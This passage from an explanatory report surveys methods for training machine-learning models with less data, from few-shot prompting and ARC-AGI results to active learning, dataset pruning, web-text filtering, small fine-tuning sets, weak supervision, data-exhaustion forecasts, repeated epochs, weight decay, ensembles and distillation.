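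They then plotted accuracy against the number of examples for both methods. If *n*_H(*a*) is the number of examples that the new layer needs to reach accuracy *a*, and *n*_P(*a*) the number needed with the prompt, the prompt's value is the average gap:

$$\text{value} = \frac{1}{a_2-a_1}\int_{a_1}^{a_2}\big(n_H(a)-n_P(a)\big)\,da$$

The range from *a*₁ to *a*₂ covers the accuracies that both methods reach. To test how much the answer words mattered, Le Scao and Rush also replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names.

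| Task | Value of the prompt, in examples | Value with names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 752 | 453 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 282 | −122 |
| CB: is the writer committed to a claim? | 90 | 12 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | −424 | −70 |

On CB, which has only about 250 examples, the prompt lost most of its value when the answers were names. On MNLI it lost very little, because the model had enough examples to learn what each name stood for. On WiC the prompt made performance worse. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on that task, so perhaps pretraining taught both models little that a prompt could help them use.

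Saving a fixed number of examples helps most when a developer has few. The prompt for MNLI saves 3,506 examples, which would greatly help someone with 100 but is less than 1 percent of the 392,702 examples in MNLI. The wording of a prompt usually made less difference than chance variation between training runs.

### Prompts and generated code in place of datasets

Current language models can do many tasks well enough that developers skip fine-tuning. In a June 2025 talk, Andrej Karpathy called this Software 3.0, adding a third stage to his earlier scheme of written code and learned programs. To sort reviews into positive and negative, he said, a programmer can write rules, train a classifier on 10,000 reviews of each kind, or write a paragraph telling a language model what to do. Paul Graham's spam filter needed about 8,000 sorted messages in 2002. Today a developer could make a usable filter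 by describing spam in a prompt, and change it by editing a sentence.

For tasks with known rules, such as payroll, the developer can also ask a language model to write ordinary code. The finished code costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and can be inspected. A prompt suits tasks whose rules nobody can write down, but it requires running a large model for every message, and the model may give different answers to the same message. If the task depends on private knowledge, such as which customers a company treats as urgent, the developer still has to supply that knowledge in words or examples.

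Neither method removes the need for test data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure that a filter makes mistakes on fewer than 1 percent of messages. A filter that makes mistakes on exactly 1 percent would get all 300 of 300 random messages right with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So the developer needs about 300 labelled messages, still far fewer than 8,000, and more if the filter makes any mistakes on them.

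### Unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

The web is full of examples of familiar tasks such as sorting reviews and spam. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test learning on tasks that are new to the test taker. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule unique to that puzzle, such as filling in every closed shape. The test taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require no language or specialist facts, only ideas that children pick up by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 edition.

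In the 2025 contest for programs that run offline on limited hardware, the winner solved 24 percent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25 percent and that four teams passed 85 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked system, in which a language model writes programs that transform the grids and then tests them. The example pairs make this testing possible, because a program that gets any of them wrong must be wrong.

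ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at its release, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1 percent. The late-2026 scores on hidden games are far higher.

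| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard setup, a model can carry only its own notes from one move to the next. The other setup also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The columns differ because in-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters during a game, so the model has to rediscover anything that drops out of its context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the standard setup for this loss of context in July. With either setup, these models learn new games from little experience. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*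 that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from practice on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so the model's training data must have included many puzzles of this kind. The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough for practice to help, even if the model had never seen the hidden ones. Chollet's team could not tell how much practice had helped or whether Google had intended it. Contest teams practise openly, and the 2025 winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles. One of Frieder's two chosen submissions for each test used parameters from additional training by trial and error.

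ARC Prize says that nobody can memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games, because the scored ones are hidden. This rules out stored solutions, but a model could still have practised on hundreds of similar games. Such practice is a good way for a developer to build a program that picks up new tasks quickly. However, the scores are a poor measure of data efficiency, because outsiders don't know how much the models practised.

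Small networks without language pretraining give a cleaner measure of how well a model can learn from a few examples. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solves 20 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. He considers ARC unsolved as a test of data efficiency if language models and large amounts of artificial data are excluded. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Models can therefore learn from a few examples without enormous pretraining, but so far they do so much less well than models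 that have had it.

### Sharing the cost of pretraining

Critics object that few-shot learning, like transfer learning, only moves the need for data to an earlier stage. Small-scale results on Omniglot support this objection. Prototypical networks made more than twice as many errors when trained on five alphabets instead of 30.

As with transfer learning, though, one round of pretraining can serve many tasks. Suppose that a prompt replaces 10,000 labelled examples of 100 tokens each, which saves a million tokens per task. The savings would then equal GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of pretraining after 300,000 different tasks. That is a great many for one company, but not for all the users of a popular model combined. The case is stronger for TabPFN, whose pretraining took eight graphics processors two weeks, used no real data, and is reused for every table the model is given. *Scaling Laws, Tabular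 Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) describes this as promising for insurers, who often have little data on unusual kinds of cover.

The cost of pretraining can be spread only across tasks that it prepared the model for. Chollet and colleagues argue that current models reason well only in fields that their training data covers, and that people don't have this limit. The ARC-AGI-3 results have weakened the claim for games, though perhaps only because developers added games to the training. A model may have learned nothing relevant to an unusual factory machine or a language with few written texts. The developer then has to collect examples for that task and bear their full cost.

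## Can a small, well-chosen dataset do the work of a large one?

A developer who has to pay for every label can choose which examples to label. In active learning, the training program makes this choice. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, picks one or a few for a person to label, retrains the model on them, and uses it to pick the next ones.

### Seven labels instead of a hundred

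Suppose a component works below a certain temperature and fails above it, and a program has to learn that temperature. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses a problem of this kind to show how much active learning can reduce the number of labeled examples needed.

An ordinary learner gets labels for 100 random temperatures and puts the threshold at the lowest one labeled a failure. The true threshold lies between that temperature and the next lower one in the sample, so on average the learner is wrong on about 1 percent of new cases.

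An active learner starts with the same 100 temperatures, unlabelled and in order, and requests a label for the middle one. If the component works there, it will work at every lower temperature too, so nobody needs to test those. The learner then requests a label for the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The threshold has 101 possible positions among 100 points, and each label rules out about half of those that remain. Seven labels are enough, because they can distinguish up to 2^7 = 128 positions.

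The gap widens as the allowed error shrinks. An error of 0.1 percent takes about 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen ones, and an error of 0.01 percent takes 10,000 random labels or 14 chosen ones. In general, the ordinary learner needs about 1/ε labels and the active one about log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error. Most random labels are wasted on temperatures far from the threshold, where the answer is already clear. The active learner still needs the full pool of 100 temperatures, but very few of their labels.

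### Why real problems rarely save this much

Suppose instead that the component fails only within a narrow band covering 1 percent of temperatures. Halving can't begin until a labeled temperature falls inside the band, which takes about 100 labels if temperatures are chosen at random. Until then, each "works" label rules out only the bands that contain that temperature. Dasgupta proves that no cleverer way of choosing temperatures avoids this long search. Once the band is found, about seven more labels locate each edge. A band covering a quarter of all temperatures would take only about four random labels to find. Active learning therefore saves the fewest labels on rare categories, such as fraud or an unusual disease.

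Wrong labels are a different problem, because a single one sends the search into the wrong half permanently. If each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48 percent of the time. Asking several people about each case fixes this if their mistakes are equally likely on every case. But people usually find the cases near the boundary hardest, and those are the ones an active learner selects. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites proofs that savings as large as in the threshold example are impossible in general with errors of this kind. Such savings become possible if the program may decline to answer the hardest cases.

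Neural networks also have no line of candidates to cut in half. The usual substitute is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where the model's probability is closest to one half. Early in training, the model has learned too little for its uncertainty to be a good guide, and a large batch of uncertain cases may contain many near-duplicates. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites several experiments in which active learning did no better than random labelling, or did worse. It also notes that published results for random labelling vary by up to 13 percent on the same dataset with the same settings, so a small gain over a single random run could be luck.

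Careful selection can save a lot of data. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) reports training small programs to sort texts with up to 80 percent fewer labels than random selection needed, a data-efficiency factor of up to 5. The labels came from a large language model that charges for each answer. Google announced a 10,000-fold reduction in August 2025, but the experiment summarised in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 from experts. That is a factor of a few hundred, and some of it must come from the higher quality of the experts' labels.

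In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language software. Of the 138 who had run short of labelled data, 94 percent agreed that it is still a limiting factor. Respondents rated active learning as effective in about two thirds of 33 recent projects. Their complaints included the work of setting it up and the difficulty of predicting what it would save. The team recruited partly among people who had published on active learning, so the method is probably less popular elsewhere.

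### Pruning a dataset that already has labels

If somebody has already labelled all 100 temperatures, a program trained on only the two on either side of the threshold would do as well as one trained on all 100. Data pruning tries to find such examples in real datasets. The developer trains a network briefly, scores every example by how difficult it is for the network, drops the examples with the lowest scores, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. One common score, EL2N, is the size of the error on an example after ten epochs of training, averaged over about ten networks.

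Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that pruning can make error fall faster than the power laws that make learning curves shallow. They first analysed a perceptron mathematically. This is a one-layer classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary. With random examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/*m*. Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples makes the error fall quickly at first, but it then returns to the same power law. The curve stays steep only if the developer keeps a smaller and smaller share as the original dataset grows. The error then falls at least exponentially, so each additional batch of kept examples divides it by about the same factor.

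Image networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet also improved faster than a power law over the range the team tested. But the gains depend on a large starting dataset and an accurate score. In the perceptron theory, the score comes from a rough first classifier. If that classifier's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. Most of the scores that worked on small datasets did poorly on ImageNet, where even with the best ones the team could drop only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. The team could prune much more of the data used to fine-tune a pretrained network, which did as well after fine-tuning on a tenth of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

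*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that pruning by score generally stops working when the developer keeps 30 percent of the data or less, the range where the exponential gains should appear.

These curves also count only the examples kept after pruning. Developers must still collect the discarded examples, and usually label them, before a program can identify them as redundant, so this kind of pruning saves little besides training time. Sorscher's team therefore built a score that needs no labels. They grouped images by their self-supervised features and counted those far from every group's centre as hard. On ImageNet, the score matched the best label-based one until the team removed more than 20 to 30 percent of the images, so a developer could prune first and then pay to label only the images that remain.

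### Hard examples or easy ones?

Keeping the hardest examples works when data is plentiful, but Sorscher's team found that keeping the easiest ones works better when data is scarce, both in theory and on CIFAR-10. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, and hard ones help refine it. For example, a network that has seen only a few ordinary swans learns little from a photograph of one with its head underwater.

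Hard examples also include mislabeled ones. If 5 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong and a developer keeps only the hardest 20 percent of examples, including all the mislabeled ones, a quarter of the remaining labels are wrong.

*Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data* (Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested the benefits and risks of pruning data in materials science. The team, from Michigan Technological University and the University of California, Los Angeles, trained networks to predict how densely electrons are packed at each point in a material, given the nearby atoms. They had tens of millions of such points from computationally demanding quantum simulations. In their October 2026 revision, they used three methods to remove up to 99 percent of the points.

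Keeping only the hardest points made errors rise sharply once more than 40 to 60 percent of the data was gone. Random removal did better, preserving the original accuracy until 40 to 80 percent was gone, depending on the material. Coverage-centric selection, which keeps points from every level of difficulty, did best, preserving accuracy until 80 or 90 percent was gone.

The team then used the predicted densities to calculate each material's energy. Chemists usually accept an energy error of up to 1 kilocalorie per mole. The table gives the results for coverage-centric selection.

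| Material | 90% removed | 99% removed | Unfamiliar cases, 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | within limit | within limit | within limit |
| Water | within limit | within limit | not tested |
| Silicon-germanium-tin alloy | within limit | within limit | within limit, except near it for larger systems |
| Chromium-iron-cobalt-nickel alloy | within limit | slightly over | over |

The unfamiliar cases included missing atoms, higher temperatures and new mixtures of the same metals. For the four-metal alloy, the network trained on all the data kept its errors on new mixtures within the limit, but the one trained on 1 percent did not. With missing atoms, even the network trained on all the data had errors slightly over the limit.

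According to Hossain and colleagues, the data are redundant because electrons respond mostly to nearby atoms, so the same local arrangements keep recurring. The network receives 236 to 295 numbers for each point, but by most of the team's estimates these vary in only about 65 to 90 independent ways. The overall saving is less than 99 percent because, as Łysoń (2026) points out in *Zabrali modelom AI aż 99% danych*, the computationally demanding simulations still had to run first. Training was about three to six times faster on the smallest datasets. To run fewer simulations, researchers would have to predict which ones were redundant beforehand.

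### Cleaning up the web

Raw web text contains far more redundant data than a physics simulation does. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on text with the duplicates removed needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy, and they reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

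Exact copies are easy to find, but many pages differ only in a date or an advertisement. A standard method called MinHash splits each page into overlapping runs of a few words, gives every run a pseudo-random number and stores the smallest. For two pages with sets of runs *A* and *B*,

$$P(\text{same smallest number}) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the share of their runs that they have in common. FineWeb, a collection that Guilherme Penedo and colleagues released in 2024, repeats this with 112 different numberings in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If *s* is the share of runs in common, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14. This catches 77 percent of pairs that are three quarters alike and only 5 percent of those that are half alike.

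Removing more duplicates isn't always better. When Penedo's team took one of the oldest web crawls and removed every page that also appeared in later crawls, less than a tenth of the text remained. Models trained on the remaining text did worse than models trained on the removed text. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so the pages found only once included a lot of junk.

Quality filtering tries to remove junk directly. To compare filters, Jeffrey Li and colleagues set up DataComp-LM in 2024, which supplies 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed training code so that only the choice of data differs. The best filter they tested was a simple classifier based on words and short phrases. They trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from helpful text, namely answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, and kept the 10 percent of already cleaned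 pages that it scored as most like the helpful text. This beat more elaborate methods, including having a language model judge each page.

DataComp-LM's final dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 percent of the original pool. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 2.6 trillion tokens on this dataset plus some code and mathematics, scored 64 percent on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66 percent after about 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is only rough, because the two models differed in more than their data. It also includes only the tokens used in training, and DataComp-LM's method needs a huge pool of text, most of which it discards.

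In late 2024, Dan Su and colleagues at Nvidia objected that strict filters discard about 90 percent of the text and leave too little for long training runs, such as one of 15 trillion tokens. Their dataset, Nemotron-CC, matched DataComp-LM's on MMLU while keeping four times as much distinct human-written text, partly by combining several classifiers that favour different pages. As with easy and hard examples, the best filter depends on how much data the developer has to spare.

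Other filters measure how informative a text is. The Decoder's *MIT's perplexity-based data pruning helps big language models learn faster* describes experiments in which a model with 125 million parameters scored text by perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicted each token. Pruning by this score improved models more than 30 times larger, in one case by over two percentage points. The best scores to keep differed between collections, perhaps because a difficult essay and a page of gibberish can both have high perplexity. Selection methods also increasingly reward variety. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that balances the usefulness of the chosen examples against their similarity to one another, with a mathematical guarantee on the result.

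### Does the order matter?

A developer can also keep all the text but put the easy material first, as schools do, which researchers call curriculum learning. Early results for language models were discouraging. In *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, Campos (2021) tried a range of language-based orderings and found no compelling evidence that any helped.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with over 200 models trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Ordering text by difficulty let models reach the baseline's performance in 18 to 45 percent fewer steps during the early and middle parts of training, a data-efficiency factor of about 1.2 to 1.8. The lasting benefit was smaller, an improvement of up to 3.5 percent when the ordered text was used as a warm-up before switching to random order.

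The best measures of difficulty were simple. They were the variety of words, how far a text can be compressed, and a readability score from the 1940s:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 87, and text with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 29. These scores take very little computation, so even a small gain may be worthwhile. They do not reduce the amount of text a developer must collect for a full training run.

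### A thousand examples for fine-tuning

The largest reductions in data come from fine-tuning. Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta reported in 2023 that LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model, learned to answer questions helpfully from 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. More often than not, they preferred LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve a smaller model's answers.

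In 2025, two teams got similar results for mathematics. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,000 problems, with worked solutions generated by a Google model. They removed faulty examples and problems that either of two existing models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on this set, called s1K. AIME is a difficult contest for American school pupils, and MATH500 is a set of 500 easier contest problems.

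| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 84.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 11 | 90.6% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 8 | 91.2% |
| 1,000 with the longest solutions | 10 | 90.4% |
| s1K | 15 | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | 16 | 92.8% |

Training on the chosen thousand examples worked about as well as training on all 59,000, and took 7 hours of processor time instead of 394. Choosing examples only for variety or only for length led to much lower scores on AIME, but the test has just 30 problems, so a difference of three or four problems could be chance. The other team, Yixin Ye and colleagues, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples, and the resulting model, LIMO, scored 57 percent on AIME.

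A common objection is that these examples teach the model very little and mostly draw out skills it learned in pretraining. Zhou's team largely agreed, proposing that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in pretraining. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent, which is hard to explain unless the model already knew most of what it needed.

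Ye's team provided more direct evidence by fine-tuning an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples. That model solved only about 10 percent of the AIME problems. The newer model had seen more and better mathematics in pretraining, so the 817 examples had more existing knowledge to draw out. In 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared a fine-tuned chat model with its base model and found that their first choice of token matched about 78 percent of the time. Many of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings and warnings. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem can also improve a model greatly, and the problem itself is unlikely to be the source of that skill.

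Some of what these examples draw out may be memorized answers. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave a related Qwen2.5 model the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time.

The objection does not hold for every task. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks kept rising as a power of the number of fine-tuning examples. If fine-tuning taught only format, the gains should have stopped early. A thousand examples seem to be enough only when pretraining has covered the skill thoroughly.

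### Rules that write the labels

Weak supervision takes the opposite approach to LIMA and uses many unreliable labels that take little effort to produce. A programmer writes rough rules, called labelling functions, each of which labels the examples it applies to and skips the rest. For instance, one rule might label messages containing "click" as spam, and another might label messages from people in the user's address book as not spam. A program then combines the rules' outputs into labels for training a network.

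The program needs to know how far to trust each rule, and it can estimate this without any correct labels. Suppose rules A, B and C vote on every message. A and B agree on 74 percent of them, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. For each pair, let *m* be twice the agreement minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the rules make their mistakes independently, are equally accurate on spam and ordinary mail, and are right more often than not, the accuracy *a* of rule A satisfies

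$$2a - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{AB}\,m_{AC}}{m_{BC}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

Rule A is therefore right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. If spam and ordinary mail are equally common, and B and C label a message spam while A labels it ordinary, the combined label gives a 51 percent probability of spam, because B and C together slightly outweigh A.

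The method fails when the rules make the same mistakes. Three rules that all depend on the word "click" will agree even when they are wrong, and the calculation will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. A developer still needs some hand-labelled examples to check the result.

Snorkel AI, a company that sells weak supervision software, reports that Google used its software to label 684,000 items for a topic classifier in a few minutes. The resulting classifiers were about as good as ones trained on tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples. These figures come from the vendor and leave out the time experts spent writing the labelling rules.

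Weak supervision brings hand-written code back into Karpathy's scheme, in which the dataset replaced the source code, by having programmers write rules that label the training data. These rules can be much cruder than the ones in Graham's first spam filter, because the network also learns from clues in the messages that the rules don't cover. When spammers change their wording, the programmer can edit one rule and relabel the whole collection in minutes.

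## What can extra computing power do when new text is scarce?

A language model needs no labels for pretraining, so its training data is limited by how much text people have written. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text are good enough for training, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80 percent chance that language models would first use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

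The date depends partly on how developers divide their computing power between larger models and more text. At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI, the institute behind the forecast, expected the text to last until about 2028. But developers often train a smaller model on more text per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. If developers typically used five times the ratio, the text would run out by 2027.

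In 2022, the institute had forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. It moved the date later for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Developers could also train on the same text more than once, which multiplied it by another two to five. The figure of 300 trillion tokens therefore counts some text more than once, and the number of different tokens is closer to 60 to 150 trillion.

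The first year of the forecast range is almost over. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, including some generated by other models. The leading American developers don't publish their token counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of text they have left to use.

New human writing also makes up a shrinking share of the web. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the companies want books printed before 2022, in lots of 1,000 to a million, to get text that no chatbot wrote. Other languages have much less text than English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content. The Chinese government has a 2028 plan to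 build national datasets.

Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3 percent a year, while the computing power that developers spend on pretraining quadruples every year. At those rates, five years would bring 16 percent more text and about 1,000 times as much computing power. A developer whose computing power quadruples needs twice as much text to keep to the Chinchilla ratio. Doubling every year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, a developer would reach 300 trillion in a little over four years.

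After that, the simplest way to use more computing power is to train a larger model on the same text. Epoch AI calculated that this could improve results as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power normally would. Progress would then level off, because a larger model does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

### Training on the same text again

Image networks usually make many passes through their training data, but most early large language models made only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much further passes help by training more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. One model of that size made one pass through 178 billion different tokens, and another made four passes through 44 billion. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

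The team fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repeats (one less than the number of epochs), and *R*\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Each pass over the data helps slightly less than the one before.

| Epochs | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
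|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the dataset |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

Training for four epochs, or passes through the same text, works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. After 16 epochs, another pass helps only about 37 percent as much as a pass through the same amount of fresh text, and no amount of repetition helps more than having a dataset 16 times as large.

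The formula is too optimistic about long training because it assumes that extra passes over the text never do harm. Models overfit when they repeat their text too often. One model trained for 44 passes began to get worse partway through, and its final loss was much higher than the formula predicted.

Repetition also takes a lot of computing power. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many epochs and parameters as the Chinchilla formula recommends. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computation. They found it better to increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters. Adding Python code to the training text helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

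### Weight decay

Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text if computing power is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the usual approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first several epochs and then overfitted. Making the model larger barely helped. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss this approach reached was 3.75.

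They then increased the weight decay, a standard setting that limits overfitting. Besides its usual correction, every training step then shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero. In simplified form, a step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta) - \eta \lambda \theta$$

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the weight decay. A parameter can stay large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero. A pattern that recurs throughout the text will do this, but an accidental detail of one web page usually won't, so the model memorises less.

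The best λ for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the 0.1 that developers usually use. With λ at 3.2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's highest step size of 0.001, a parameter that no example affects would shrink by half in about 220 steps, compared with about 6,900 at the usual setting.

With the weight decay, step size and number of epochs all adjusted for each model, larger models did better again. For *N* billion parameters, the loss followed

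$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. Kim's team compared methods by these limiting losses because any comparison at a fixed model size would depend on how much computing power they allowed.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of models that make each prediction together. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses on that token are 0.51 and 2.30, which average 1.41. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.35, which has a loss of 1.05. Ensembles help most when their members make different mistakes.

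Kim and colleagues trained each model in the ensemble on the same 200 million tokens, but with different random starting values and the text in a different order. They then averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities, which has an effect similar to averaging the probabilities themselves. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful clues, while separately trained models learn different ones.

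An ensemble did better when each member trained with twice the number of epochs and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model. Each member then overfits a little more, but averaging cancels much of the harm.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (limits are estimates) |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
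| Infinitely many models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 |

To convert these losses into amounts of text, the team also tuned the usual approach on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and drew a curve through the results. On that curve, the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. But nobody can train the infinitely many, infinitely large models that this loss assumes, and the estimate depends on several extrapolations in a row. The usual approach would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble the team actually trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match the best single model.

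Training the ensemble of five large models takes about 11,000 times as much computation as training a model sized by the Chinchilla ratio. For 200 million tokens, that ratio gives a model with 10 million parameters, trained in one pass. The five models have 700 times as many parameters in total, and with the team's ensemble settings each makes 16 passes. If computing power keeps quadrupling every year, it will take almost seven years to grow 11,000-fold.

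### Putting the ensemble into one small model

An ensemble is also slow to use, because every member has to run for every token. Distillation reduces this computation by training one small "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is a larger model or an ensemble. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

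The best single model trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement while using an eighth as much computation to run as the ensemble. Its loss was also lower than the estimated limit for an infinitely large single model.

A model can also improve on its teacher when the two are the same size. A single 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on a mix of that text and the real text did much better than the first. This is surprising because the generated text contains no facts that were missing from the original. The researchers argue that the student works like a small ensemble, because it combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a new random start. Mixing in the real text seems to matter, since models can deteriorate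 when they train only on the output of other models.

The lower losses also led to better answers. On three sets of school-level science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble beat the best model with the usual weight decay by about 9 percent on average.

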